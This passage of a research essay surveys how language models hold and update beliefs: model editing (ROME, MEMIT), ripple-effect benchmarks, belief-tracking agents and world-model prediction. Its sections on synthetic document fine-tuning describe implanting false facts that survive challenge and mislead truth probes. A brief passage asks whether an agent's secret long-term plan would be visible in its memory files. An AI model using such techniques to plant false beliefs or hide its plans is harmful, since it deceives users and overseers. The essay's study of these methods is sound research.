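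Degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, tested this on a model small enough for them to control all its training data. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens from facts about people and places, and trained an 83-million-parameter model on it from scratch. The model memorised more than 90 per cent of the 100,000 facts, but its probabilities for related sentences were inconsistent. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and the model's error on this rule was 0.22, where 0 is perfect. The error was 0.34 for sentences joined by "and", and 0.40 when the researchers compared a statement with the claim that the statement is true.

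These figures show that a network can learn facts well without becoming coherent. They are a poor guide to large models, though, because this network apparently never learned what "and" and "not" mean, whereas any current chatbot has.

It is less clear which number to test in a large model. Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express 80 per cent confidence about Beyoncé's latest album in two ways. It can give the title *Cowboy Carter* a probability of 0.8, or it can write, with probability 1, that it is 80 per cent sure the album is *Cowboy Carter*. Post-training encourages models to express uncertainty in words, and on some benchmarks it has made their token probabilities less accurate. A researcher who checks only the token probabilities or only the written statements may therefore misjudge the model's confidence.

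Finally, beliefs should change in proportion to the evidence, and Hase and colleagues cite mixed results on whether models' beliefs do. During further training, models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative. But when they answer from retrieved documents, they often rely on poor signs of trustworthiness. Users have also talked chatbots into some false claims but not others.

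### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Changing a model's belief raises the frame problem again. Suppose a designer wants a model to hold that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Other beliefs about the tower should then change too, but many more beliefs should stay the same. Researchers mostly test edits with false facts like the Rome example because the model is unlikely to have learned them in training.

| Belief | After the edit |
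|---|---|
| The country it is in | Changes to Italy |
| Directions from Berlin | Change |
| Nearby sights | Change from the Louvre to the Colosseum |
| Whether Paris has a famous iron tower | Changes |
| Its height | Stays the same |
| Who built it | Stays the same |
| Where the Colosseum is | Stays the same |
| Where the 1889 World's Fair took place | Depends on what the edit means |

In model editing, beliefs correspond to fluents and the edit corresponds to an action. The designer states one change and needs the model's other beliefs to change or stay the same accordingly. Inertia keeps the height and the builder unchanged, but someone or something still has to work out the exceptions, and a model has far more beliefs than the household robot had fluents.

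Inertia alone doesn't settle the last row. The Eiffel Tower was built for the World's Fair in Paris. If engineers moved it to Rome last year, the fair still took place in Paris. If the tower has always been in Rome, much of history has to change, and it could change in several ways. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) recounts how logicians came to separate these cases. Belief update follows a change in the world, while belief revision takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" doesn't indicate which one the designer wants. *EVEDIT* (2024) makes part of the choice explicit by defining an edit in terms of the old knowledge, the new fact and a "deduction anchor", from which the consequences follow.

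Even a clear instruction to change one belief can leave it unclear how other beliefs should change. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The two might be both American, both Canadian or both something else, and there is no agreed method for deciding how probable each possibility should become.

Meng and colleagues made the Eiffel Tower edit by changing a small part of the network. They first looked for where a model recalls such facts. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". They ran the model again with random noise added to the numbers that stand for "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original activity at a single point in the network. If this brought the answer back, activity at that point must help recall the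 fact.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the layers, which processes each token separately, and little came from attention.

Their editing method is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing (the name has nothing to do with the city). It treats one feed-forward layer as a look-up table. The matrix W turns a key k, the numbers that stand for the subject, into a value v, the numbers for what the model recalls about it. The method computes the key k\* for "Eiffel Tower", searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Rome", and replaces W with

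Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where C summarises the keys of ordinary text and Λ is proportional to the gap between v\* and what the layer returned before. The new matrix gives v\* for the tower and disturbs the values for other keys as little as possible. This is a law of inertia too, but it applies to the numbers in a matrix, and a small change in those numbers need not correspond to a small or sensible change in beliefs.

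The edit spread to some other beliefs. Meng and colleagues report that when they asked the edited GPT-J about travelling to the tower from Berlin, it treated the tower as being in Rome. It also suggested nearby Roman sights before it had mentioned Rome, so it was not just repeating the new sentence.

However, *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the edit worked only when the prompt named the Eiffel Tower. When a prompt approached the fact from the other direction, without naming the tower, the model wrote about the Colosseum. When the prompt was about Paris, the model still placed the tower there. This happens because the method makes the edited layer return the new value only for the tower's own key. An edit could also affect unrelated answers. After the same kind of edit moved the Louvre to Rome, the model answered "Rome" when a prompt mentioned the Louvre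 and then asked where Barack Obama was from.

One sample from an edited GPT-2 XL shows how hard such results can be to score. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reports that the model, after an edit that placed the Louvre in Rome, wrote that a Pope Hadrian had established it there in 1108. This is a mistake if the museum moved, since moving a museum doesn't change who founded it, but a pope would be a reasonable guess if the Louvre had always been in Rome.

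### How far an edit spreads

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for measuring such knock-on effects. Its three sets contain 4,000 edits, with about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. It should then follow that Prince is Carminowe's sibling, and that the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has a brother called Carminowe. Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister, and his mother should not change.

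The researchers counted only edits that worked on the original question, and only test questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. The table gives GPT-2 XL's percentage accuracy after edits by three methods. MEMIT is a later version of ROME that can make many edits at once.

| What the question tests | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject's other properties stay the same | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |
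| Logical consequences follow | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| The edit combines with facts about the new object | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| The edit combines with facts about another subject | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |

The first row tests the frame problem in its narrow sense. The model had answered questions about these properties correctly before the edit, and it got more than 60 per cent of them wrong afterwards. The other three rows test ramifications, and the results were no better. Accuracy on logical consequences was especially low for popular subjects, which have more facts connected to them. GPT-J edited with ROME scored 5.5 per cent for popular subjects and 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen ones.

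Averaged over all six kinds of question in the benchmark, the editing methods scored between 38 and 66 per cent. Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method, which left the network unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. With this prompt, GPT-3 averaged between 78 and 90 per cent on the three sets. It scored lower on logical consequences, at 31 to 69 per cent, partly because it often declined to answer.

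Hase and colleagues went further and calculated how much each belief should change. In their artificial world, where a person studied affects what job they are likely to have:

p(job | person) = Σ p(job | school) × p(school | person)

The sum runs over all schools. An ideal Bayesian reader of the corpus estimates p(school | person) by counting the sentences that name each school for that person and adding one to every count. Suppose there are three schools, and for a certain person eight sentences name the first, one names the second and none name the third. Their probabilities are then 9/12, 2/12 and 1/12. An edit equivalent to 208 new sentences naming the third school raises its probability to 209/220, or 0.95. If 70 per cent of that school's students become politicians, compared with 10 per cent at the other two, the probability that this person is a politician should rise from 0.15 to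 0.67.

The network did not update its beliefs this way. Hase and colleagues looked at edits that should also have changed the most likely answer to a second question, such as the person's job. After these edits, the network gave the new school almost every time. On the second question, its agreement with the Bayesian reader fell from 97 per cent to 1 per cent, as would be expected if it had kept its old answers. Its answers about other people hardly changed. Dennett's R1 failed in the same way when it did not infer that moving the wagon would also move the bomb.

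All these results come from old or very small models, and most concern methods that researchers have since improved, but they suggest why the problem is difficult. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces unwanted changes to correlations in the network's internal space, so that beliefs stored in similar ways change together whether or not one implies the other. In an example from the LessWrong post, an edit to what the word "cheese" comes from changed the model's answers for some kinds of cheese, but not its answer for "fromage", the French word for cheese.

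### Teaching a fact with documents

Models get their beliefs from their training text, so another way to change a belief is to train them on more text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model uses the description to write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents. The researchers then trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

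The long description addresses the ambiguity found in the Eiffel Tower edit. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, or something might keep it the same, and the description can specify which. The method still faces the ramification problem, but the description and the model-written documents spell out many of the consequences before training begins.

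Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to obviously false claims, such as the altered law of gravity above. For comparison, they tried the most convincing of 20 prompts and AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME. They used three tests of how deeply the model held each belief, shown here for the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

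| Aspect of depth | Examples of tests |
|---|---|
| Generality | Write code for a smart oven; estimate a bakery's maintenance budget |
| Robustness | Answer from first principles after a warning about false training; defend the belief in a debate with another model |
| Internal representation | Check whether probes trained to detect truth classify the false statement as true |

AlphaEdit did badly throughout. Prompting and document training both led the model to use the false fact in tasks only indirectly related to it. Under pressure, prompted models often gave up the belief, while document-trained models mostly kept it unless it was one of the most obvious falsehoods. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning of up to 1,200 tokens did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs. But models held some of these beliefs inconsistently. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems,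 yet identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

An ordinary truth probe classified most of the falsehoods as true whether they were implanted by document training or by prompting, even though the prompted models abandoned those beliefs when challenged. A truth probe therefore can't establish by itself that a model holds a belief firmly.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and trained the probe to tell true from false across many subjects. After document training, the probe identified most of the false facts, but it missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Even the successful detections are hard to interpret, because the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages. The probe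 may have detected the style of the documents rather than the model's doubt about the fact.

Document training needs a separate run for each set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any fact a user placed in a special tag. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag each time, and tested it on new false facts. On simple questions, the original model relied on the new fact without mentioning the tag in 9 per cent of answers. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000.

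The original model scored low partly because Sutradhar and Roger did not count an answer as belief if it mentioned where the fact came from, and the model almost always mentioned this when it went along with a fact in the tag. Training left the beliefs weaker under challenge than those of models trained on a single fact. A further round of training penalised any mention of the tag and raised the scores but, as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge, it trained the model directly on their measure of belief.

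They also found that models trained to believe one false fact became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, including well-known places such as Hogwarts and names invented for the test. The models' scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed, so the usual benchmarks would not have revealed the damage. The model that took facts from the tag kept most of its ability to tell real from fictional. Someone listing what an edit should leave unchanged would be unlikely to include this ability.

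### What is left for the designer

A designer who starts from a pretrained model doesn't have to write down its beliefs but does have to find out what they are. That requires deciding whose beliefs to measure. Wilder asks whether they belong to the base model, the model with a particular system prompt, or the model with a whole conversation in its context. If Andreas is right that a model represents many possible authors, an edit may change the beliefs of only some of them. Hase and colleagues suggest this as one reason edits fail to carry over to new contexts. The practical answer is to test the model with the prompt and setting it will be used in, and to examine its actions as well as its answers.

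Correcting a belief is harder than the published success rates suggest. Most experiments replace a true belief with a false one, while a designer usually wants to do the reverse. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work in which inserting falsehoods was easier than correcting mistakes. They also doubt that pretraining teaches a model to revise what is stored in its weights, since the training text is fixed and nothing in the process requires such revision. But pretraining does reward a model for tracking changes within a single text, as in the story about Ana's door. That may be why stating a fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights in RippleEdits, and it is a reason to keep facts that change often as text outside the network.

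How firmly a model should hold a belief depends on the model's purpose. Slocum and colleagues count it as a success when a model defends an implanted belief against every argument. That standard suits experiments that need a model to be wrong about something. A household robot should keep believing that a window is shut when a visitor idly denies it, but drop the belief as soon as its camera shows the window open. A model that resists the visitor would score well on robustness tests, but so would one that also ignored the camera.

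## Agents that keep an explicit record of their beliefs

Facts that change often may be better kept as text than in a network's weights. A designer can do this by giving a language agent a written record of its beliefs to act on. Researchers built agents around such records long before language models existed.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman and colleagues proposed the belief-desire-intention architecture in the 1980s. In it, an agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are the states it would like to bring about, and its intentions are the desires it has decided to pursue. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the usual cycle. A belief revision function checks new sensor readings against the existing beliefs. The agent then generates desires, filters out those it can't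 achieve, and carries out a plan for the rest. A programmer has usually written the plan in advance.

Suppose the household robot's camera shows that the kettle is empty. The revision function deletes the belief that the kettle is full. The robot wants to make tea and to clean the cupboard, adopts making tea as its intention, and runs its stored plan for filling the kettle. Anyone can look up what the robot believed when it acted. But a programmer still had to write the revision function and decide which other beliefs should change when the kettle is empty, so the frame and ramification problems remain.

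Older knowledge-based systems have an "Ask" operation, which queries the stored facts, and a "Tell" operation, which adds to them. A language model answers questions but has no proper "Tell", as Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology*. If a user tells a chatbot that Google has a new chief executive, the chatbot can use this for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change, so the next user gets the old answer.

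Recent designs supply the missing operation by keeping the agent's beliefs in a file or database outside the model. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends letting the model propose beliefs and draft plans, while the surrounding program uses explicit rules to decide which of them to adopt. Many language agents are simpler and let the model write directly to the record.

### Reading an agent's beliefs

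The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that we can read what such an agent believes. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. For each resident, the program keeps a "memory stream", a record in English sentences of everything the resident observes. A language model, GPT-3.5, rates each memory's importance, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The program adds these conclusions and plans to the stream. One resident, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited all the others and asked what activities they would like.

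Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that the best candidate for an agent's belief that P is a sentence in its memory stream that says P. They check this against several theories of belief, including Dennett's and those based on dispositions to act. Fodor required beliefs to be internal states that have meaning, cause behaviour and mostly obey the common-sense generalisations about belief and desire. The sentences in the stream seem to meet all these conditions, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that for these agents the "language of thought is English". Eric Schwitzgebel's theory is an exception because it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, and a language agent without them would be at most a borderline believer.

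The obvious objection is that the text is an incomplete record of the agent's beliefs. A reader commenting on an earlier essay by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini pointed out that people draw on beliefs stored in their synapses as well as those they put into words, and asked how much of this text can capture. A language agent also has beliefs stored in the model's weights. The resident who planned the party must have assumed that guests need to know when a party starts, but this assumption need not appear in its files. If the weights contained a false assumption about parties, reading the files would not reveal it.

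Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the network is hard to interpret and compare it to the neurons that underlie a person's beliefs. They add that the weights don't change while the agent runs, so to follow a secret long-term plan, the model would have to store it in the memory files, where people could read it. This is a good reply for anything the agent learns while running, but not for beliefs from training, which are available at every step without being written down. The network also selects which memories to use, so the files show what the agent could have taken into account on a given day, but the relevance problem is still handled inside a network that nobody can read.

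### Acting on a written belief alone

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, tested whether a model can do without its history and act only on a belief it has written itself. At each step their agent calls the same language model twice:

b_t ~ π(· | I, b_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

a_t ~ π(· | I, b_t)

Here π is the model and I is the task instructions. In the first call, the model writes a new belief based on its previous belief b, its last action a and the resulting observation o. In the second, it chooses an action based on the new belief. The program then discards the old belief, action and observation.

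One of the tasks is Wordle, a game in which the player has six guesses to find a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are in the word and which are in the right place. In the example, the secret word is GUARD. After one guess, the model's belief is that the word contains R, but not in second place, and does not contain C, O, N or Y. Based on this belief, the model guesses STARE. After seeing the result, it updates its belief to put A third and R fourth, and adds S, T and E to the excluded letters.

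The written belief loses no useful information, since the best next guess depends only on which words are still possible. But it doesn't list those words. GUARD, DWARF, WHARF and QUARK all fit, and the model has to supply them from its weights, so even in this small game the agent acts on more than the written belief.

A theoretical reason to prefer a belief to a full history is that different histories can lead to the same belief. If the agent had made the same two guesses in the opposite order, the same words would still be possible, so an ideal player would choose its next guess in the same way. A language model that reads the history sees a different text and may choose differently. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that language models generally don't meet the requirement that the same belief lead to the same choice, which it calls belief measurability. A written belief helps only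 if the model words it the same way in both cases, or isn't sensitive to differences in wording.

Lidayan and colleagues compared three versions of the agent. The first saw the full history, the second saw it and also wrote a belief before acting, and the third, ABBEL, saw only the belief. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 on 40 instances each of Wordle, Twenty Questions, the code-breaking game Mastermind, a city-guessing game, a murder mystery and a customer service task.

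Gemini did about as well with ABBEL as with the full history on most tasks, and much better on the murder mystery, where the full-history version tended to keep collecting clues until it ran out of turns. The DeepSeek models generally did worse with ABBEL, except in Twenty Questions. With 40 instances, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about eight points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

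Adding a written belief to the full history rarely improved results and sometimes made them much worse. This comparison is the most relevant to the claim about pretraining because the model gets a record and still keeps the full history. These models apparently did not need a written record for tasks of at most 20 turns. DeepSeek R1 often ignored the written belief and worked out the situation again from the history.

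### How a written belief goes wrong

An agent that has discarded its history can't use it to check its belief. Lidayan and colleagues give an example from Mastermind, where the player guesses a four-digit code and learns only how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere. The code was 4518, and R1's belief correctly allowed twelve codes, all starting with 45. R1 guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were in the right place and the other was not in the code. Of the twelve codes, only 4518, 4527 and 4537 fit this answer. But R1 made up an earlier guess and its feedback, concluded from them that the code ended in 7, and kept only 4527 and 4537, so its belief excluded the correct code from then on.

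In other cases the model reasoned badly about a real observation, for example by assuming that a code couldn't contain the same digit twice. A later observation may contradict the false belief and lead the model to correct it, but by then the agent has wasted turns that it may need.

The agent also repeated questions, because the model often left its belief unchanged when a customer answered "I'm not sure". A complete belief state would include the fact that the customer doesn't know the answer, but the model did not identify this as information to record.

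Lidayan and colleagues reduced these problems with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the choices that earned rewards more likely. In a three-character version of Wordle, they also rewarded the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whenever its written belief matched the correct one, which a program can compute exactly. The trained agent did better than one trained with the full history.

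In another experiment, the agent had to answer several questions by searching a collection of documents. The table gives the average number of questions it answered correctly.

| Agent | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, untrained | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Written belief only, untrained | 0.53 | 1.28 | 1.62 |
| Full history, trained | 0.79 | 2.54 | 3.06 |
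| Written belief only, trained | 0.73 | 2.40 | 3.57 |

Before training, the same small model answered four times as many questions correctly on 16-question tasks when it kept a written belief as when it kept its full history, even though the full history contained everything it had found. So the model handled a long history badly, but the belief also gave it an extra round of reasoning at every step, which may explain part of the difference. After training on two-question tasks, the full-history agent did slightly better than the belief agent on tasks with two and eight questions. It did worse only on tasks with 16, where its longest context was about nine times as long as the belief agent's.

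A written belief doesn't always show where it came from. One belief in this experiment is that James Madison was the fourth president of the United States. The agent may have found this in a document, but the model surely knew it already. Lidayan and colleagues warn that when they penalised long beliefs, a model could shorten them by searching less and answering from its weights.

### Adding degrees of confidence

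A summary usually records one version of the facts and leaves out the alternatives, but including the alternatives takes space. *LAMB* (2026) points out that a text covering several hypotheses has to repeat their shared evidence for each one, so an agent with limited space either forgets findings or settles on one hypothesis too early.

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's belief as a list of short claims instead of whole hypotheses. Each claim has one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. For example, the agent might list as confirmed that it is in the kitchen, as probable that the key is still in the living room, and as possible that a chest in an unvisited bedroom contains the object it needs. This list is much shorter than one giving a probability for every possible state of the house, but it leaves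 out how the claims depend on each other. If the key is either in the chest or in the drawer, finding the drawer empty should make the chest more likely, but the labels alone don't capture this connection.

The agent uses two copies of a small language model. The belief model receives the goal, the previous list of beliefs and the latest observation, and writes a new list. The policy model receives the goal, the new list and the latest observation, and chooses an action. The belief model is not allowed to write down plans, so its list contains only what the agent takes to be true.

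Under its instructions, the belief model must mark a claim as almost certain if it was "observed previously" and nothing has contradicted it since, which is the law of inertia written in English. It must also cover the agent's location, the exits, the objects that matter for the goal, what the agent is carrying and its progress. A person has therefore chosen the fluents and written the default, as McCarthy and Hayes would have done, but has not written any frame axioms.

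Singh and colleagues first trained the belief model on examples from a larger model, GPT-5.4 mini, mainly to teach it the format. Then they trained both copies together by reinforcement learning. The policy model earned a reward of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. The belief model's reward was

R = format × ¼ (tracking + correctness + diversity + success)

where format is zero for a badly formed list. Diversity rewards the use of many different labels, and success rewards finishing the task early. For correctness, another language model compared the claims and their labels with the true state of the game. Tracking is

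[new facts recorded / (new facts recorded + new facts missed)] × (1 − outdated claims / all claims)

If the belief model records three of four new facts and leaves one outdated claim in a list of ten, it scores 3/4 × 9/10 = 0.675. Dropping a claim that is still true doesn't lower this score, so the agent learns to keep such claims mostly because forgetting them makes it fail at its task.

### Gains and their causes

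Singh and colleagues trained their agent on Quest, a text game in which the agent moves between rooms, opens doors and containers, and fetches an object. They tested it on harder Quest games and on two games it had not trained on, Treasure, in which it searches a maze, and Cooking, in which it finds and follows a recipe. The table gives average success rates across the three games, in per cent. In *PABU* (2026), one model both keeps a short text belief and acts on it. MEM1, an earlier system, carries its reasoning forward as memory.

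| Agent | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Model without further training | 4.7 | 65.3 |
| Trained with full history | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| MEM1 | 37.3 | 45.0 |
| PABU | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Agent-BRACE with two labels only | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Agent-BRACE with an unchanging belief model | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| Agent-BRACE with a plain summary | 39.4 | 45.3 |

Agent-BRACE beat the agent trained with the full history by 14.5 points with the smaller model and 5.3 with the larger one. With Qwen3-4B, it led by 14 points on Quest and 8.5 on Treasure, but on Cooking it scored 69 per cent, below both the full-history agent (75.5) and the model without further training (69.5). On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it solved 30.7 per cent, compared with 27.9 for the full-history agent.

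In the last two rows, the agent did worse than the one trained with the full history when its belief model did not learn along with the policy, and worse still with a plain summary. A written record therefore helped models of this size only when they had learned to write a useful one.

That training used information that an agent in a real house would not have, because the correctness reward depends on the true state of the game. Without the correctness and tracking rewards, Qwen3-4B averaged 75.3 per cent, barely above the full-history agent. Without the examples from GPT-5.4 mini and the game-specific parts of the instructions, it averaged 69.3 per cent, below the full-history agent. Agent-BRACE also had two trained copies of the model, while that agent had one.

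The labels were only partly reliable. Claims marked "confirmed" were true at least 95 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues also computed a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), where lower is better. It improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. That is still worse than the 0.25 a model would score by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, although they describe it as better than chance. Part of the problem is that the scoring treats "unknown" as a probability of zero. In the early steps, 68 per cent of the claims labelled "unknown" were true, which is bad if the label means "false" but not if it means "no evidence".

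### Missing knowledge or nowhere to keep it

If adding a record alone improves an agent's performance, the agent was tracking its situation imperfectly without it. This doesn't imply that the model lacked knowledge about the world. Someone who can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper but not in their head knows the multiplication tables in both cases. An agent that loses a key may not know that keys stay where people leave them, or it may know this but have no access to the observation of where the key was. It may also have both the knowledge and the observation but fail to connect them. ProRAC rewrites the state after every action, and its results on blocksworld don't distinguish between these explanations either.

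*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) separates two of these possibilities on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. It compares a record of what the agent has seen with one that also includes beliefs about where unseen objects might be. The memory-only record helped Llama and Qwen agents in some settings, and the record with beliefs did consistently better. Both records stored the same observations, so storage alone can't explain the additional gain. The models may still have known where such objects usually are but not used that knowledge when choosing where to look.

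A more direct test would have a program give the agent a correct belief state at every step. If the agent then acted well, that would suggest it had struggled to keep track of the state. If it still acted badly, it would have been missing other knowledge or failing to use what it had. Lidayan and colleagues could run this test in their three-character game, where they already compute the correct belief to grade the model's belief.

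All the agents in these comparisons use models with post-training, so the comparisons don't test pretraining alone. The results are evidence against the idea that small models can manage long tasks without either a record or task-specific training. They are much weaker evidence about larger models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the ABBEL tests, gained little from writing its beliefs down when it could still see the full history.

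## Using a model to predict how a world changes

An agent that keeps a written belief can update it after each observation, but to plan, it has to predict the result of an action before taking it. Researchers test this by giving a language model the complete state of a small world and an action, and asking for the complete next state. This tests whether the model can predict what the action changes and also reproduce everything that stays the same.

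### A cup in a sink

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, built the dataset ByteSized32-State-Prediction for this task. They recorded the states of 31 text games about everyday and elementary-science tasks, such as mixing paint, as structured lists of objects and their properties. The dataset has 76,369 transitions from one state to the next, and they tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them.

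In one example, a player turns on a sink with a cup in it. The direct effect is that the sink is on. As a ramification, the environment then fills the cup, while the stove stays as it was. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict direct effects and environmental changes separately, and both in one step. They also compared two output formats, the whole next state and a list of differences from the old state. The table gives percentage accuracy when the prompt included human-written rules.

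| GPT-4's task | Something changes: whole state | Something changes: differences | Nothing changes: whole state | Nothing changes: differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effects of the action | 77.1 | 68.4 | 77.5 | 90.2 |
| Changes made by the environment | 38.6 | 22.2 | 73.8 | 92.3 |
| Both in one step | 59.9 | 51.6 | 63.5 | 73.9 |

The best score for both steps together, on transitions where something changes, was 59.9 per cent. But the results where nothing changes bear more directly on the frame problem. GPT-4 could have got the objects right by copying its input, and it still failed more than a third of the time when it wrote out the whole state in one step. (Some of these failures may concern the player's score, which it also had to predict.)

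A list of differences has the law of inertia built in, since anything left off the list is taken to stay the same. This format made predictions better when nothing changed but worse when something did.

When GPT-4 had to predict all the changes in one step, it also failed to update some properties that it had updated correctly when asked only about the environment's changes. It could evidently work out these ramifications but did not always do so, as critics of the stronger claims would expect. Other errors involved arithmetic, such as calculating a temperature, or knowledge of how a camera focuses.

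GPT-4's accuracy on changing states fell only from 59.9 to 54.1 per cent when the prompt contained no rules. The prompt still included one or two example transitions from another game, and property names may have revealed some rules. Even so, most of GPT-4's correct predictions did not depend on stated rules, which supports the weakest version of the claim about pretraining.

### From one step to ten

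If a simulator is right 59.9 per cent of the time at each step, the chance that it gets ten steps right in a row is 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues use this calculation to argue that GPT-4 would be a poor simulator. They didn't run GPT-4 for ten steps, though, and always gave it the correct current state.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that nothing corrects them, and that something changes at every step. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) explicitly makes the same independence assumption for a language agent's plans.

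The independence assumption could be too optimistic, because the simulator bases each prediction on the last, so one error could lead to others. But a wrong property may not affect anything that matters later. In a small comparison on five games that were especially hard for GPT-4, four of the researchers averaged 80 per cent, compared with the model's 49 per cent. By the same calculation, the researchers would have an 11 per cent chance of getting ten steps right. People with that score can still plan ten steps ahead, because they don't need to predict every property of every object.

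### Learning to leave things alone

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, used the same games to train a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They reported results separately for transitions that change the state and those that don't. This matters because their averages imply that about 59 per cent of the test transitions were unchanged, so a program that simply returned its input would score about 59 per cent overall while getting every changed state wrong.

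Wu and colleagues first trained the model on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer automatically. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward R of 1 if the predicted state, score and completion status are all correct, and 0 otherwise. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

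Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

If two answers out of eight are correct, each of them gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The original model got only 0.08 per cent of the changed states right, so without the first stage it would rarely have had a correct answer to learn from.

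| System | Unchanged | Changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, simple reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, tailored reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |
| Returning the input (calculated) | 100% | 0% | about 59% |

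With the simple reward, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 34.7 percentage points on unchanged states and 8.9 on changed ones. The model mainly became better at leaving states unchanged, and overall it still did slightly worse than returning the input.

The need for this training counts against the strongest version of the claim, that pretraining removes the difficulties by itself. But the evidence comes from one very small model, which had already had some post-training. A model that can predict that a stove stays put can also still make a mistake when copying out ten objects in a strict format. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting, and part from learning the rules of the games, since the training transitions apparently came from the same 31 games.

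### Preconditions and effects, applied by rule

Alternatively, a model can describe what an action requires and what it does, and a fixed procedure can then update the state. In *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried this for cooking. GPT-4 wrote more than two thousand plans of about twenty actions each, with preconditions and effects for every action. The researchers used these plans to train two small models, one to predict preconditions and the other to predict effects.

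To simulate an action, the first model lists its preconditions, and GPT-4 checks whether the current state satisfies them. If it does, the second model lists the effects E, and GPT-4 finds the facts in the current state S that contradict them. The new state is

S′ = (S − facts that contradict E) ∪ E

Everything else carries over, much as in STRIPS, so nobody has to write frame axioms. But suppose onions are frying in a pan on the stove, and someone moves the pan to the table. The effect "the pan is on the table" contradicts "the pan is on the stove", so GPT-4 should remove the older fact. The effect doesn't openly contradict "the onions are frying". To remove that fact, GPT-4 has to infer that onions stop frying when the pan leaves the heat, so the ramification problem now arises in the search for contradictions.

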